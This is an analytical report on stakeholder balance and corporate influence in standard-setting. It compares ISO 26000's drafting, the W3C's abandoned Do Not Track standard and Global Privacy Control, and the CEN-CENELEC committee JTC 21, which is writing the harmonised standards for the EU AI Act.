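In 2010 ISO published ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility for all kinds of organisations. Its 106 pages cover human rights, labour practices, the environment, consumer issues, fair business practices, community development and how organisations govern themselves. Governments usually settle such matters by law or treaty, and critics had long accused ISO of writing standards to suit industry. So ISO set up a working group to write the guide in which industry was only one of six categories of member, which it had never done before.

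### How ISO shared out the seats

The other five categories were government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as environmental and human rights groups, and a mixed category of academics, consultants and others. According to SOMO's *The ISO Working Group on Social Responsibility* (2007), a briefing that urged NGOs to join, each national standards body could nominate up to six experts, with no more than two from the same category. Organisations with liaison status could send two each.

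Diller (2012), a legal adviser at the ILO writing in a personal capacity, describes other safeguards in *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking*. NGOs had to disclose their sources of funding, and were not supposed to get a significant part of their money from companies. Such a rule might have exposed the American fire marshals' links to the chemical industry much earlier.

ISO also paired people from richer and poorer countries in every leadership post. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies ran the secretariat together. The pairing balanced countries but not interests, because ISO's management board had given both top posts to company employees. The chair worked for Suzano, a Brazilian paper company, and the first vice-chair worked for Volvo.

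A trust fund helped under-represented groups attend. Its donors included the Finnish government, the Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies, Novo Nordisk, Sony and the chair's employer. By 2007 experts from poorer countries outnumbered those from richer ones, but SOMO reports that many struggled to follow meetings held in fast English without translation. Over five years about 450 experts took part. By May 2010 the experts and observers came from 99 countries and 42 organisations, according to ISO (2010).

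The categories were never equal in size. In February 2007, industry had 25% of the members, consumers 11% and labour 7%. But an agreement that ISO and the ILO signed in March 2005 strengthened labour's position. ISO promised that the guide would be fully consistent with international labour standards, which would take priority in any conflict. The leaders of the working group and its subgroups had to consult the ILO at each drafting stage, and the ILO could bring employers' and workers' organisations into any subgroup.

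Ward (2011), in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility*, says this gave the ILO a different status from all the other participants. Its representatives, often allied with the international unions, pushed hard for their interpretation of labour law. Ward, who took part for IIED, a development research institute, admits to not being neutral but had no obvious reason to exaggerate the ILO's power.

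### Whose comments changed the draft

For the first time, ISO published its members' comments. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, could therefore check all 2,052 comments on an early draft against the next draft. They coded a comment as accepted if the new draft adopted all or most of it, rejected if the draft adopted little or none, and neutral if the result was mixed or the comment proposed no change. To test their consistency, both researchers coded the same fifth of the comments, and their agreement score was 0.89.

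The table combines their counts with the membership figures. The percentages of comments accepted and rejected are calculated from their totals. The remaining comments were neutral.

| Category | Members | Comments | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 27% | 19% |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 23% | 19% |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 30% | 24% |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 28% | 18% |
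| NGOs | 63 | 264 | 25% | 14% |
| Academics, consultants and others | 77 | 236 | 29% | 20% |

National mirror committees and all the categories acting jointly sent another 429 comments, of which 22% were accepted.

Balzarova and Castka compared the categories with a coefficient that runs from −1, if every comment is rejected, to 1, if every comment is accepted. Where a category has more comments accepted (a) than rejected (n), out of a total of t, the formula is:

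acceptance = (a² − a × n) / t²

For industry this gives (186² − 186 × 131) / 683², or about 0.02. All six categories scored between 0.01 and 0.03, so the researchers concluded that the committee had treated them alike. They thought industry had the most influence because it sent the most comments.

But the coefficient is not very sensitive, because more than half of the comments were neutral, which pulls every score towards zero. Even if the committee had accepted all of industry's other comments, industry would have scored only 0.22. The plain percentages are more informative, and they also show no sign that the committee favoured industry's comments over those from consumers, workers or NGOs.

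The volume of comments made a difference. Industry had 25% of the members and got 186 comments accepted, while consumers, labour and NGOs together had 35% and got 164 accepted. Treating each comment equally favours the groups with the resources to write the most.

But an accepted comment does not always show influence. The researchers also counted a comment as accepted if it merely supported text that stayed in the draft. About half of all comments dealt with matters such as clarity, repetition and usefulness, and the researchers counted an improvement in wording the same as a new obligation.

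Industry did worse in the larger disputes that Balzarova and Castka describe. It wanted to leave out how organisations govern themselves, but NGOs got the subject included. It wanted the guide to disclaim any relation to legal compliance, but the next draft called respect for the rule of law a fundamental principle. Industry also failed to change the wording on supply chains. It did win on certification, which consumer delegates wanted but ISO had ruled out before the working group existed. Consumers' repeated requests for certification probably help explain why they had the highest rejection rate.

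### What the national bodies controlled

Counting comments can't settle whether the process was fair. In *Transnational governance, deliberative democracy, and the legitimacy of ISO 26000*, Hahn and Weidtmann (2016) examine this question using deliberative democracy, a theory that judges rules by who could join the discussion and how they argued, as well as by votes. International rules have no electorate behind them, so their legitimacy has to depend more on inclusion and discussion.

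Ward found the process relatively democratic, though easier for fluent English speakers and driven by a few committed people. The first meeting was chaotic, with more than 200 people trying to agree on procedure. The group later gave most of the drafting to a task force of 24. It chose the members with the six categories and the balance between richer and poorer countries in mind. Unlike the American balance rule, the balance requirement here extended to the people who wrote the text.

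Inclusion was weaker because national standards bodies chose most of the experts. The employers' organisation IOE complained in September 2010 that many bodies had barely consulted the groups their experts were supposed to represent. An expert did not have to belong to the group they represented. The ILO made much the same criticism ten years later, so employers were not alone in objecting. Some national bodies had let each group elect its own representative, while others assigned people to categories.

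The national mirror committees had gaps too. In a survey that Diller cites, half the experts from poorer countries and 76% of those from richer ones said all six categories took part in their country's committee. Only 43 experts replied, and one represented labour.

The working group decided by consensus rather than by vote. When a member kept objecting, the chair had to consider the member's category, and whether the member's country was rich or poor, when deciding whether the objection was important enough to prevent consensus. This could give a small category more influence than its share of the membership. But once the text went to a ballot, the national bodies decided whether it passed.

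The 2009 committee draft received 46 of 69 votes, exactly the two-thirds it needed, according to 26k-estimation's *Analysis of the voting results, end of March 2009* (2009). The next draft passed in February 2010 with 18 of 78 votes against, and two more votes against would have stopped it. The working group's leaders reviewed the opinions of the 42 liaison organisations before going ahead, as ISO (2010) reported. The ballot also produced 2,650 comments, according to ANSI's *ISO confirms international standard on social responsibility as final draft* (2010).

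Eight of the 18 opponents were Iran, Libya and six Gulf monarchies. Many national delegations had objected that the draft's references to discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation conflicted with religion, national law and local culture. At its last meeting the working group replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships", and all six monarchies then voted for the standard. A delegate who wanted to keep the original term could argue for it in the working group, but could not stop national bodies from making its removal a condition of their support.

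NGOs did better on what a company should do where national law falls short of international norms, which Ward considers perhaps the most controversial question in the text. Several NGO experts wanted a minimum standard of behaviour based on international law. The American and Canadian government experts disliked that basis, and the Chinese delegation insisted that national law must always come first. The final text defines the norms by reference to international law, as the NGOs wanted. It says organisations should respect both the norms and the rule of law, and should follow the norms as far as they can where the two conflict.

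The final ballot in September 2010 was much less close, with 66 countries in favour, five against and 11 abstaining, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard*. The five were the United States, Cuba, India, Turkey and Luxembourg.

### Why ISO 26000 offers no certificate

The project began with ISO's consumer policy committee, which reported in 2002 on possible standards for corporate social responsibility. ISO then asked an advisory group of 24 people, two of them from NGOs, whether to go ahead. Many industry commentators feared that NGOs would use a standard for companies to attack those companies. In 2004 the group recommended covering all organisations instead, and writing guidance rather than requirements that an auditor could check. The member from the conservation group WWF dissented, arguing in part that the guide should be mainly for business.

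ISO's management board accepted the majority's advice. The formal project proposal ruled out certification by outside auditors and required the drafters to write "should" rather than "shall". Balzarova and Castka say that opinion had been split over certification, and that dropping it gave the different groups a project they could all accept. So the balanced committee never had a real chance to decide how much force its document would have.

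The committee's members argued about certification anyway. Consumer delegates wanted a way to verify companies' claims, and NGOs warned that organisations could adopt only the parts that suited them. Industry wanted an explicit statement that the guide was voluntary and even suggested replacing "should" with "could". Some industry experts also fought to keep management-standard language out of the chapter on putting the guide into practice. SOMO thought companies needed such step-by-step instructions for the guide to be useful.

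ISO 26000 states that it is not meant for certification, regulation or contracts, and that any offer to certify an organisation to it is a misrepresentation. Customers therefore cannot ask suppliers for an ISO 26000 certificate, and no one can withdraw a certificate from a company that claims to follow the guide but ignores its chapter on labour.

### Whether balance depended on a weak text

Critics can argue that industry accepted so many other groups on the committee only because the standard would bind nobody. The order of events supports them, since ISO gave up certification before it assembled the committee. Balzarova and Castka think that giving up certification also attracted NGOs that would not otherwise have joined. They suggest that certification would have made the standard stricter but the process less legitimate. They advise policymakers to be cautious about supporting such guidance,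 because its ability to bring about change is unclear.

The ILO's experience also supports this. It urged national bodies to vote for ISO 26000 but fought for years over ISO 45001, which does allow certification. Certification was one of its objections to ISO 45001, but not the only one.

Even so, several governments fought hard over a non-binding text. Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling, the ISO 26000 standard should be* reports that autocratic governments feared activists would use it to demand accountability, and that India feared richer countries would use it as a trade barrier. China lobbied other countries to vote against it, according to IHRB's *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights*. Ward explains that the trade worry had some legal basis, because under World Trade Organization rules governments are supposed to base their product regulations on relevant international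 standards. The working group could reach consensus only after adding a passage meant to keep the guide out of trade disputes.

Some balanced bodies have written stronger rules. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups and companies set up together, certifies forests, and the ILO writes binding conventions. But the council deals with a single industry, and the ILO's conventions depend on governments. ISO 26000 covered every kind of organisation and a huge range of subjects, and it seems unlikely that ISO's members would have agreed to certification on that scale.

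Defenders of the guide think it should not be judged by certification. Webb (2012), in *ISO 26000*, sees the guide as a bridge between public and private rules. Webb was lead author of the 2002 consumer report and later one of the UN Global Compact's experts in the working group, and so had an interest in the guide's success. IIED's *Standards for change* argues that the guide gave legitimacy to a broader idea of corporate responsibility that includes people other than shareholders. But it concedes that the guide has limited appeal to many companies and that its adoption is hard to measure.

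There is little evidence that the guide was later used. In a poll during the drafting, 88% of the experts expected multinational companies to use it. Years later, *Measuring the corporate managers’ attitudes towards ISO’s social responsibility standard* found little empirical evidence of how businesses were applying it. ECOLOGIA's *Changing Organizational Cultures* describes a 2014 forum in Bali where more than 200 people from mining, energy and cement companies, local government and civil society discussed the guide, and a 2022 session on its use in Dutch healthcare. These events show interest in the guide, but they do not show that any company treated its workers or neighbours better.

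The ILO's later support is better evidence that ISO 26000 was worth having. In 2020 the French standards body proposed revising the guide and adding further standards to it. The *Statement of the International Labour Office on ISO/TS/P 289* (2020) opposed both changes because they might upset a text that fully matched international labour standards. It attributed the guide's credibility to its content, almost all of which came from instruments that representative bodies had already negotiated. Using these instruments probably also made agreement easier, since the committee did not have to invent most of the rules.

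The ILO called the six categories a "half measure" because the national standards bodies had kept control. It still preferred them to the ordinary ISO committee it expected for the revision, in which the groups that had helped write the guide would have no vote.

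## Internet users: the failed web standard against tracking

From 2011 to 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that writes technical standards for the web, tried to agree on a standard called Do Not Track. It would have let people use a browser setting to tell websites not to follow them around the web. The effort is the software industry's closest precedent for the committees now writing AI standards. Do Not Track was voluntary, like ISO 26000, but advertising companies had much more to lose from it. The privacy advocates were unusually well placed, since several were computer scientists and they joined the companies in the same calls, meetings and drafting.

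### Why the signal needed an agreed meaning

When someone opens a typical web page, such as a news article, the browser also contacts the advertising and measurement firms whose content is embedded in the page. Each firm can store a cookie, a small file with a unique number, in the browser. The cookie lets the firm recognise the same browser on other sites and build up a record of what that person reads.

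*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) describes a simple signal. The browser sends the user's preference as one extra line in each request for a page or an advertisement. "DNT: 1" means that the user prefers not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" means that the user allows tracking. If the user has made no choice, the browser sends neither.

But the browser cannot make companies comply. An advertising firm that receives the signal might stop recording what the user reads, or it might only stop showing targeted advertisements and keep the records. The working group therefore had to write a second document on what a company must do when it receives the signal.

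Ten American consumer groups proposed a "Do Not Track" list in 2007, modelled on the register of people who don't want calls from telemarketers. The idea gained little support until 2010, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took it up. Browser makers then let millions of people turn on a Do Not Track signal, though hardly any websites had promised to obey it. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added the signal in the spring of 2011, months before the W3C group first met.

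### Who sat in the working group

By March 2014 the group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven "invited experts", according to *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014). Participants included browser makers, advertising firms, trade associations and privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Computer scientists from Stanford and Princeton took part, and Rob van Eijk represented the EU's data protection authorities. FTC officials followed the work from outside and spoke about it in public.

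Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and large non-profits paid $7,900. Invited experts paid nothing, but most of the advocates among them volunteered their time, while companies paid their lawyers and lobbyists to attend. W3C's *Do-Not-Track Community Group* explains that an EFF lawyer set up a side group for consumer organisations that could not keep up with the calls and emails.

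The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade associations, joined the group, as did its member associations and many of their member companies. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and invited expert, told Tene and Hughes that advertisers had packed the group to make it hard to agree on anything they opposed. Some industry participants complained instead that a few multinationals had captured the process at the expense of smaller firms.

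Even so, advocates had more influence here than in most of the earlier cases. A CDT employee co-edited the compliance document and later became a co-chair.

### Defaults, definitions and data

Advertisers could tolerate the signal as long as few people used it. On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Internet Explorer had more than half of the desktop market. In June the group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default, but Microsoft confirmed its plan in August. All six people Tene and Hughes interviewed, including advocates and industry representatives, called Microsoft's decision a disaster for the talks.

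This changed the advertisers' position. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), by the group's two co-chairs, quotes Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. He said that advertisers had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out from targeted advertising, but that this was "no longer tenable" because 20 to 25% of users were now sending it and advertisers expected the figure to approach 50%.

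In June 2013 the Alliance proposed a much narrower definition of tracking that would cover only the addresses of the pages a person visited. Under this definition, a company could delete the addresses but keep scores for the person's interests, still attached to a cookie. A Yahoo representative gave the example of a user who scored 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could then target advertisements at that user while claiming to respect Do Not Track.

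The table compares the Alliance's proposal with the draft the group was already considering and with the final text in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019).

| | Draft of June 2013 | Alliance's proposal | Final text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as tracking | Keeping or using data linked to a person or device after the page has loaded | Keeping or using the addresses of pages visited on unrelated sites, if linked to a person or device | Collecting data about a person across unrelated sites, and keeping, using or sharing it elsewhere |
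| Advertisements based on past browsing elsewhere | Not allowed | Allowed, using interest scores | Not allowed without consent |
| Unique identifiers, such as numbered cookies | Only for permitted uses, and only if there is no reasonable alternative | No specific limit | Only for permitted uses, and only if there is no reasonable alternative |

In July 2013, the co-chairs rejected the Alliance's text as a basis for further work. Apple and an association of online publishers had objected to it, as had privacy advocates.

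The group also disagreed about whether companies should stop collecting data or only stop using it for advertisements. Advertisers said they needed detailed records to detect fraud, prove that they had delivered advertisements and satisfy auditors. One trade association claimed that accounting law required some records for up to seven years. Advocates thought this would let companies keep most people's browsing histories. In 2012, EFF, Mozilla and Stanford researchers had suggested a compromise that would let companies target groups of at least 1,024 people without being able to identify anyone in them. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up unique cookies.

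### Who left, and what the text said in the end

Mayer resigned at the end of July 2013. Mayer's *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013) counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails, and said the group was 18 months behind schedule. Mayer also complained that nobody knew how much agreement a decision required. A colleague replied that this was the wrong time to leave, because the rejection of the Alliance's proposal was the biggest step forward in two years.

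The W3C manager responsible for the group announced a move to Google on 1 August. Peter Swire, the law professor who co-chaired the group, left later that month to join a White House review of intelligence agencies. The Alliance withdrew on 17 September. Mastria (2013), who ran it, wrote that Swire had rejected its proposals "out of hand" and ignored W3C procedure. Swire (2013), who no longer saw a way to satisfy both sides, answered that the group had spent more time on the Alliance's text than on any other, so much that consumer advocates had complained. The co-chairs' memorandum supports Swire on this point, although he helped write it.

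Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reported that some of the Alliance's member associations stayed in the group. In June 2014 the Alliance asked W3C to abandon the project (Associations Now, 2014), but the working group's remaining members completed both documents.

Privacy advocates got much of what they wanted in the compliance text. It bars an outside company that receives the signal from combining data about a person from different sites without consent, except for four purposes: limiting how often someone sees an advertisement, billing and auditing, security, and fixing errors. The company has to publish how long it keeps the data and may not use it to personalise what the person sees. The text also keeps the limit on unique identifiers, which the Alliance had tried to delete. A company that ignores the signal has to say so and give its reasons.

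Advertisers also got some of what they wanted. Browsers must not send the signal by default unless choosing that browser already implies a wish for privacy. A site that a person visits intentionally can still collect data and personalise its own advertisements, which favours companies with large sites. In *‘Do Not Track’*, the industry consultant Chapell called the plan great for Google and Facebook.

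The advocates' gains are less impressive than they look, because the strongest opponents had left and companies were free to ignore the text. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The group spent its last years trying to make the signal useful for managing consent under EU privacy law. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the signal from Safari the next month. By then the setting could even harm privacy, because companies can combine it with other details to recognise a particular browser (University of Oxford, 2020).

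### Delay, a fading threat and the missing law

Delay helped the companies, which could keep tracking people while the group talked. One advocate, Alexander Hanff, told Tene and Hughes that no result was a good result for industry. Anyone could reopen an old question, and the chairs had little power to close one. The list of issues eventually passed 240.

The co-chairs overruled the advertisers in 2013 and the group finished its work, but companies still did not adopt the standard, so the need for consensus is a poor explanation for the final outcome. Advocates also held out on some points, and several consumer groups thought the June 2013 draft was too weak. W3C had completed an earlier privacy standard, P3P, in 2002, but Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites published false P3P policies to get around the browser's cookie blocking.

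Delay may have mattered more because it used up the period when political pressure was greatest. At a White House event in February 2012, the Alliance promised to start honouring browser signals within nine months. The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, had popularised the idea, but later left the agency and became a telecoms lobbyist, according to Chapell. Congress did not pass the privacy law the White House had asked for.

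This explanation is plausible, but the threat was never very strong. The CPSC could write its own safety rule for blinds or dressers, whereas the FTC could generally act only against companies that broke a public promise to follow a privacy code. Promising to obey Do Not Track therefore created a legal risk that ignoring it did not. Voluntary commitments by AI companies may create the same problem. The timing also fits imperfectly. Advertisers cited the growing number of users sending the signal as their reason for withdrawing their earlier offer, not a change at the FTC.

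The standard failed mainly because no law required companies to follow it, so they could stall or reject the finished version without penalty. Technical skill helped the advocates show that the interest scores were still a form of tracking, and it won them a stronger document, but it gave advertising companies no reason to give up income when their competitors could carry on as before.

### Global Privacy Control

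A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, later gained legal force. People use it to tell websites not to sell or share their data, or use it to target advertisements elsewhere (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GPC*). Like "DNT: 1", it is a single yes-or-no message from the browser. But state laws give people a right to opt out of these practices, and many of those laws require companies to treat the signal as a valid request.

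The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) lists 11 such states, including California, Texas and New Jersey. CookieChimp's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, counts 12 by June 2026. According to the guide, Brave and DuckDuckGo send the signal by default and Firefox users can turn it on, but Chrome, Safari and Edge do not yet have it built in. A California law of October 2025 requires browsers to offer such a signal by 1 January 2027. In *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), The Markup expects the law to make it easier for people in other states to protect their data too.

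Legal duties have not produced full compliance. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites that found Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Senator Ron Wyden complained in August that many businesses disregard it when a user's internet address appears to be outside the state whose law applies, according to MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026). But regulators can now enforce these duties. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of companies that failed to honour the signal, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* (2025) reports.

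The laws also settled much of what the W3C group had argued about by specifying which uses of data people can refuse, though on narrower terms than the advocates had sought. A company that obeys Global Privacy Control has to stop selling data and targeting advertisements, but it may still collect data for other purposes. The new signal is therefore closer to the advertisers' old offer than to the text W3C published in 2019. Gilbert (2026) notes in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* that companies still have questions about how far the opt-out reaches.

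## The committee writing standards for the EU AI Act

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to meet requirements under the AI Act, whereas websites could legally ignore Do Not Track. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, assesses students or helps to run a power grid. Their providers' duties include managing risks, checking their data, keeping records and making sure that a person can oversee the system. JTC 21 is writing the standards that set out these requirements in detail. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

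In most cases, providers decide for themselves whether their systems meet these requirements, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. If a provider follows standards that the Commission has cited, its system is presumed to comply. Many high-risk systems will therefore go on sale without an outside inspection, and a weakness in a standard could pass directly into the product.

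Harmonised standards used to deal with matters such as toy flammability. Corporate Europe Observatory cites two researchers in Paris, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use these standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. It also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which considers many of the act's requirements ambiguous. For example, a provider must reduce risks to health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but the act gives no measure of what is acceptable.

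Standards bodies tend to avoid such questions by prescribing steps for a company to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the investigators that a company could complete every required step on bias and still sell a system that harms people. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that standards about process make it harder to enforce a result.

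### Five working groups behind schedule

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and amended its request in 2025. JTC 21 divides the work among five groups. The table shows where the main drafts stood in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

| Working group | Main drafts | Position in November 2025 |
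|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic advisory group | Overview of how the standards fit together | Group still resolving comments on the proposal |
| 2. Operational aspects | Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| 2. Operational aspects | Risk management | Group still reconsidering earlier decisions on comments |
| 3. Engineering aspects | Data quality; bias | Working drafts due in December |
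| 4. Foundational and societal aspects | Transparency, logging and human oversight; accuracy and robustness | Drafting under way, with newly approved scopes |
| 5. Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Commission previewing the draft before public enquiry |

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. In June 2025, ETUC's newsletter listed the ballots on data quality and bias for August, but by November the committee expected to have only working drafts, an earlier stage, by the end of the year. The public enquiry on cybersecurity had been due in July. A draft on the skills of professional AI ethicists reached public enquiry in September, ahead of every draft in the table.

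Most of the act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards late, the Commission proposed to postpone these duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. By 12 February 2026, the Commission had cited no harmonised standards for the act.

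The act lets the European Commission write its own common specifications as a fallback. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications only if the finished standards proved inadequate. The companies on JTC 21 therefore face much less regulatory pressure than American furniture makers did when they negotiated with a regulator that had already published its own rule.

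### Two counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or were named in other members' posts. It added a few from sources such as conference programmes, and found 143 people in all. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the groups Corporate Europe Observatory counted.

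| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, whereas most European companies had one.

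The European Commission, however, reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure comes from a March 2025 questionnaire in which the committee's Inclusiveness task group, chaired by ETUC, asked the experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. Outsiders can't see the full results, which are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform.

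Both figures can be right. In the LinkedIn sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, that group would have outnumbered the rest, 72 to 71. A self-employed consultant can reasonably choose either label, and neither shows who the clients are.

The two counts probably also covered different people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a letter from January 2025, puts the membership at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed many members. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants can win business that way and may be easier to find. The questionnaire could be skewed in the other direction if people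 who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it.

The Commission's position changed between its two letters. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still had the majority, but in February 2026 it cited the questionnaire. Neither letter gives a separate figure for civil society, and the only one available is the 9% from the LinkedIn sample. A majority that includes civil servants and professors is weak evidence of how many people speak for consumers or workers.

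### Who writes the text

Membership counts also don't show who does the work. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. The group wanted to expose corporate influence and may have chosen quotations that suited that aim, but people with different roles described the same habits.

A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, which lets it place colleagues in several delegations. One expert watched people from seven countries make much the same point and took it for consensus, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment from someone in another country who worked for the same company. Members hear only a speaker's name and country in meetings,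 and consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

Companies can also supply the first draft. According to Shrishak, a new standard often starts with no text, only an open call for contributions. A firm with an internal policy on AI risk can offer that policy as a draft, and the closer the standard stays to it, the less the firm will have to change. By contrast, the Swiss groups in INTERNORM had to write their proposals from scratch.

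Few public-interest delegates could keep up. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending the meetings while gathering comments from the unions was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Some industry experts, by contrast, had been doing standards work for twenty years. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Even Hallensleben, who had no obvious reason to criticise the committee, said that large companies typically had more resources than non-profits could mobilise.

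The civil society groups that stayed on the committee have been active, though ECOS mostly observes. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, according to the European Commission, and ETUC takes part in several. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms. The Commission says that civil society has clearly sent more experts to JTC 21 than to committees for other product safety laws.

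SBS, the Annex III organisation that represents small firms, provides the convenor of the most important working group. This is Working Group 2, which is developing the standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The role gives small companies a strong position against large ones but does less for the affected public, because small firms that sell AI also benefit from requirements that are cheap to meet.

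Public-interest delegates are scarcer at the next level, where national bodies vote. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three national committees that publish their membership. On the French committee, industry had more than half the seats and civil society had 4%. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and different branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered the civil society organisations.

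An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote anything. Ingvarson's count in an ISO group similarly showed that a few people did most of the talking. With so few people active, one well-prepared consumer expert could have a great deal of influence on a national committee, if a consumer organisation could spare one.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, but can present it with more or less conviction. One expert said it is possible to abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object". Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies choose the venues and that a university had hosted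 the meeting after Dublin. Hosting is poor evidence of influence, since nobody has linked it to a change in any draft.

### The refusal of ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, published in 2023, that describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and large American technology companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to meet that requirement. A company certified to the standard could then have used the same procedures in Europe as elsewhere. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

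ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, while the act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects too many older applicants, and correcting the fault would lose the vendor some customers. Under ISO's definition, the lost sales are also a risk, which the vendor may weigh against the unfairness, whereas under the act the vendor has to deal with the harm to the applicants. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights "in a way that would be inappropriate".

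Hallensleben's second objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations and their processes, whereas the act regulates products. A well-run company can still sell a bad product, much as a firm with a poor accident record could get ISO 45001 certification.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, citing its meaning of risk and the purpose of its management system. JTC 21 agreed to write its own standard, going through the international one line by line and keeping what fitted. The argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to work at ISO and IEC, but none offered proof of intent.

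This was a substantial gain for the public, but the Commission had the decisive power because it could refuse to cite the standard. Experts inside JTC 21 had also made the case, and public-interest delegates may have been among them. One expert said nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until it came up in JTC 21, where the text would support a law.

According to ETUC, JTC 21 agreed in May 2025 to hold a ballot on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. Adoption would not give companies a presumption of conformity with the act, but a customer who saw the certificate might easily assume that it did.

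The influence of the international committees extends well beyond this document. By May 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, eight of which came from ISO and IEC. The other three were technical reports, which contain no requirements. A vice president from Huawei's research arm chaired the international AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors' names for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the editors worked for companies. Dornier said the Annex III organisations would have to double their resources to take part at both levels.

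### What the Commission's officials changed

The Commission has watched JTC 21 much more closely than it usually watches a standards committee. Seven officials are registered as observers and attend plenary and working group meetings to explain what the law requires. They have no vote and do not draft the standards.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist agreed by the Commission and the standards bodies. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. By May, Working Group 1 had updated its plan for the whole set of standards, with proposals for common terminology and for checking how the standards interact. The review probably prompted at least part of this update, since the plan addressed one of the officials' main complaints.

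The checklist limits what any delegate can achieve. A requirement has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the standard should also avoid interpreting the law. These demands are hard to reconcile for bias. A test that anyone can repeat needs a number, such as the largest acceptable gap between the rejection rates of men and women, and choosing that number means deciding how much unequal treatment the law allows. If the committee leaves the number out, each provider will choose one when it assesses its own product.

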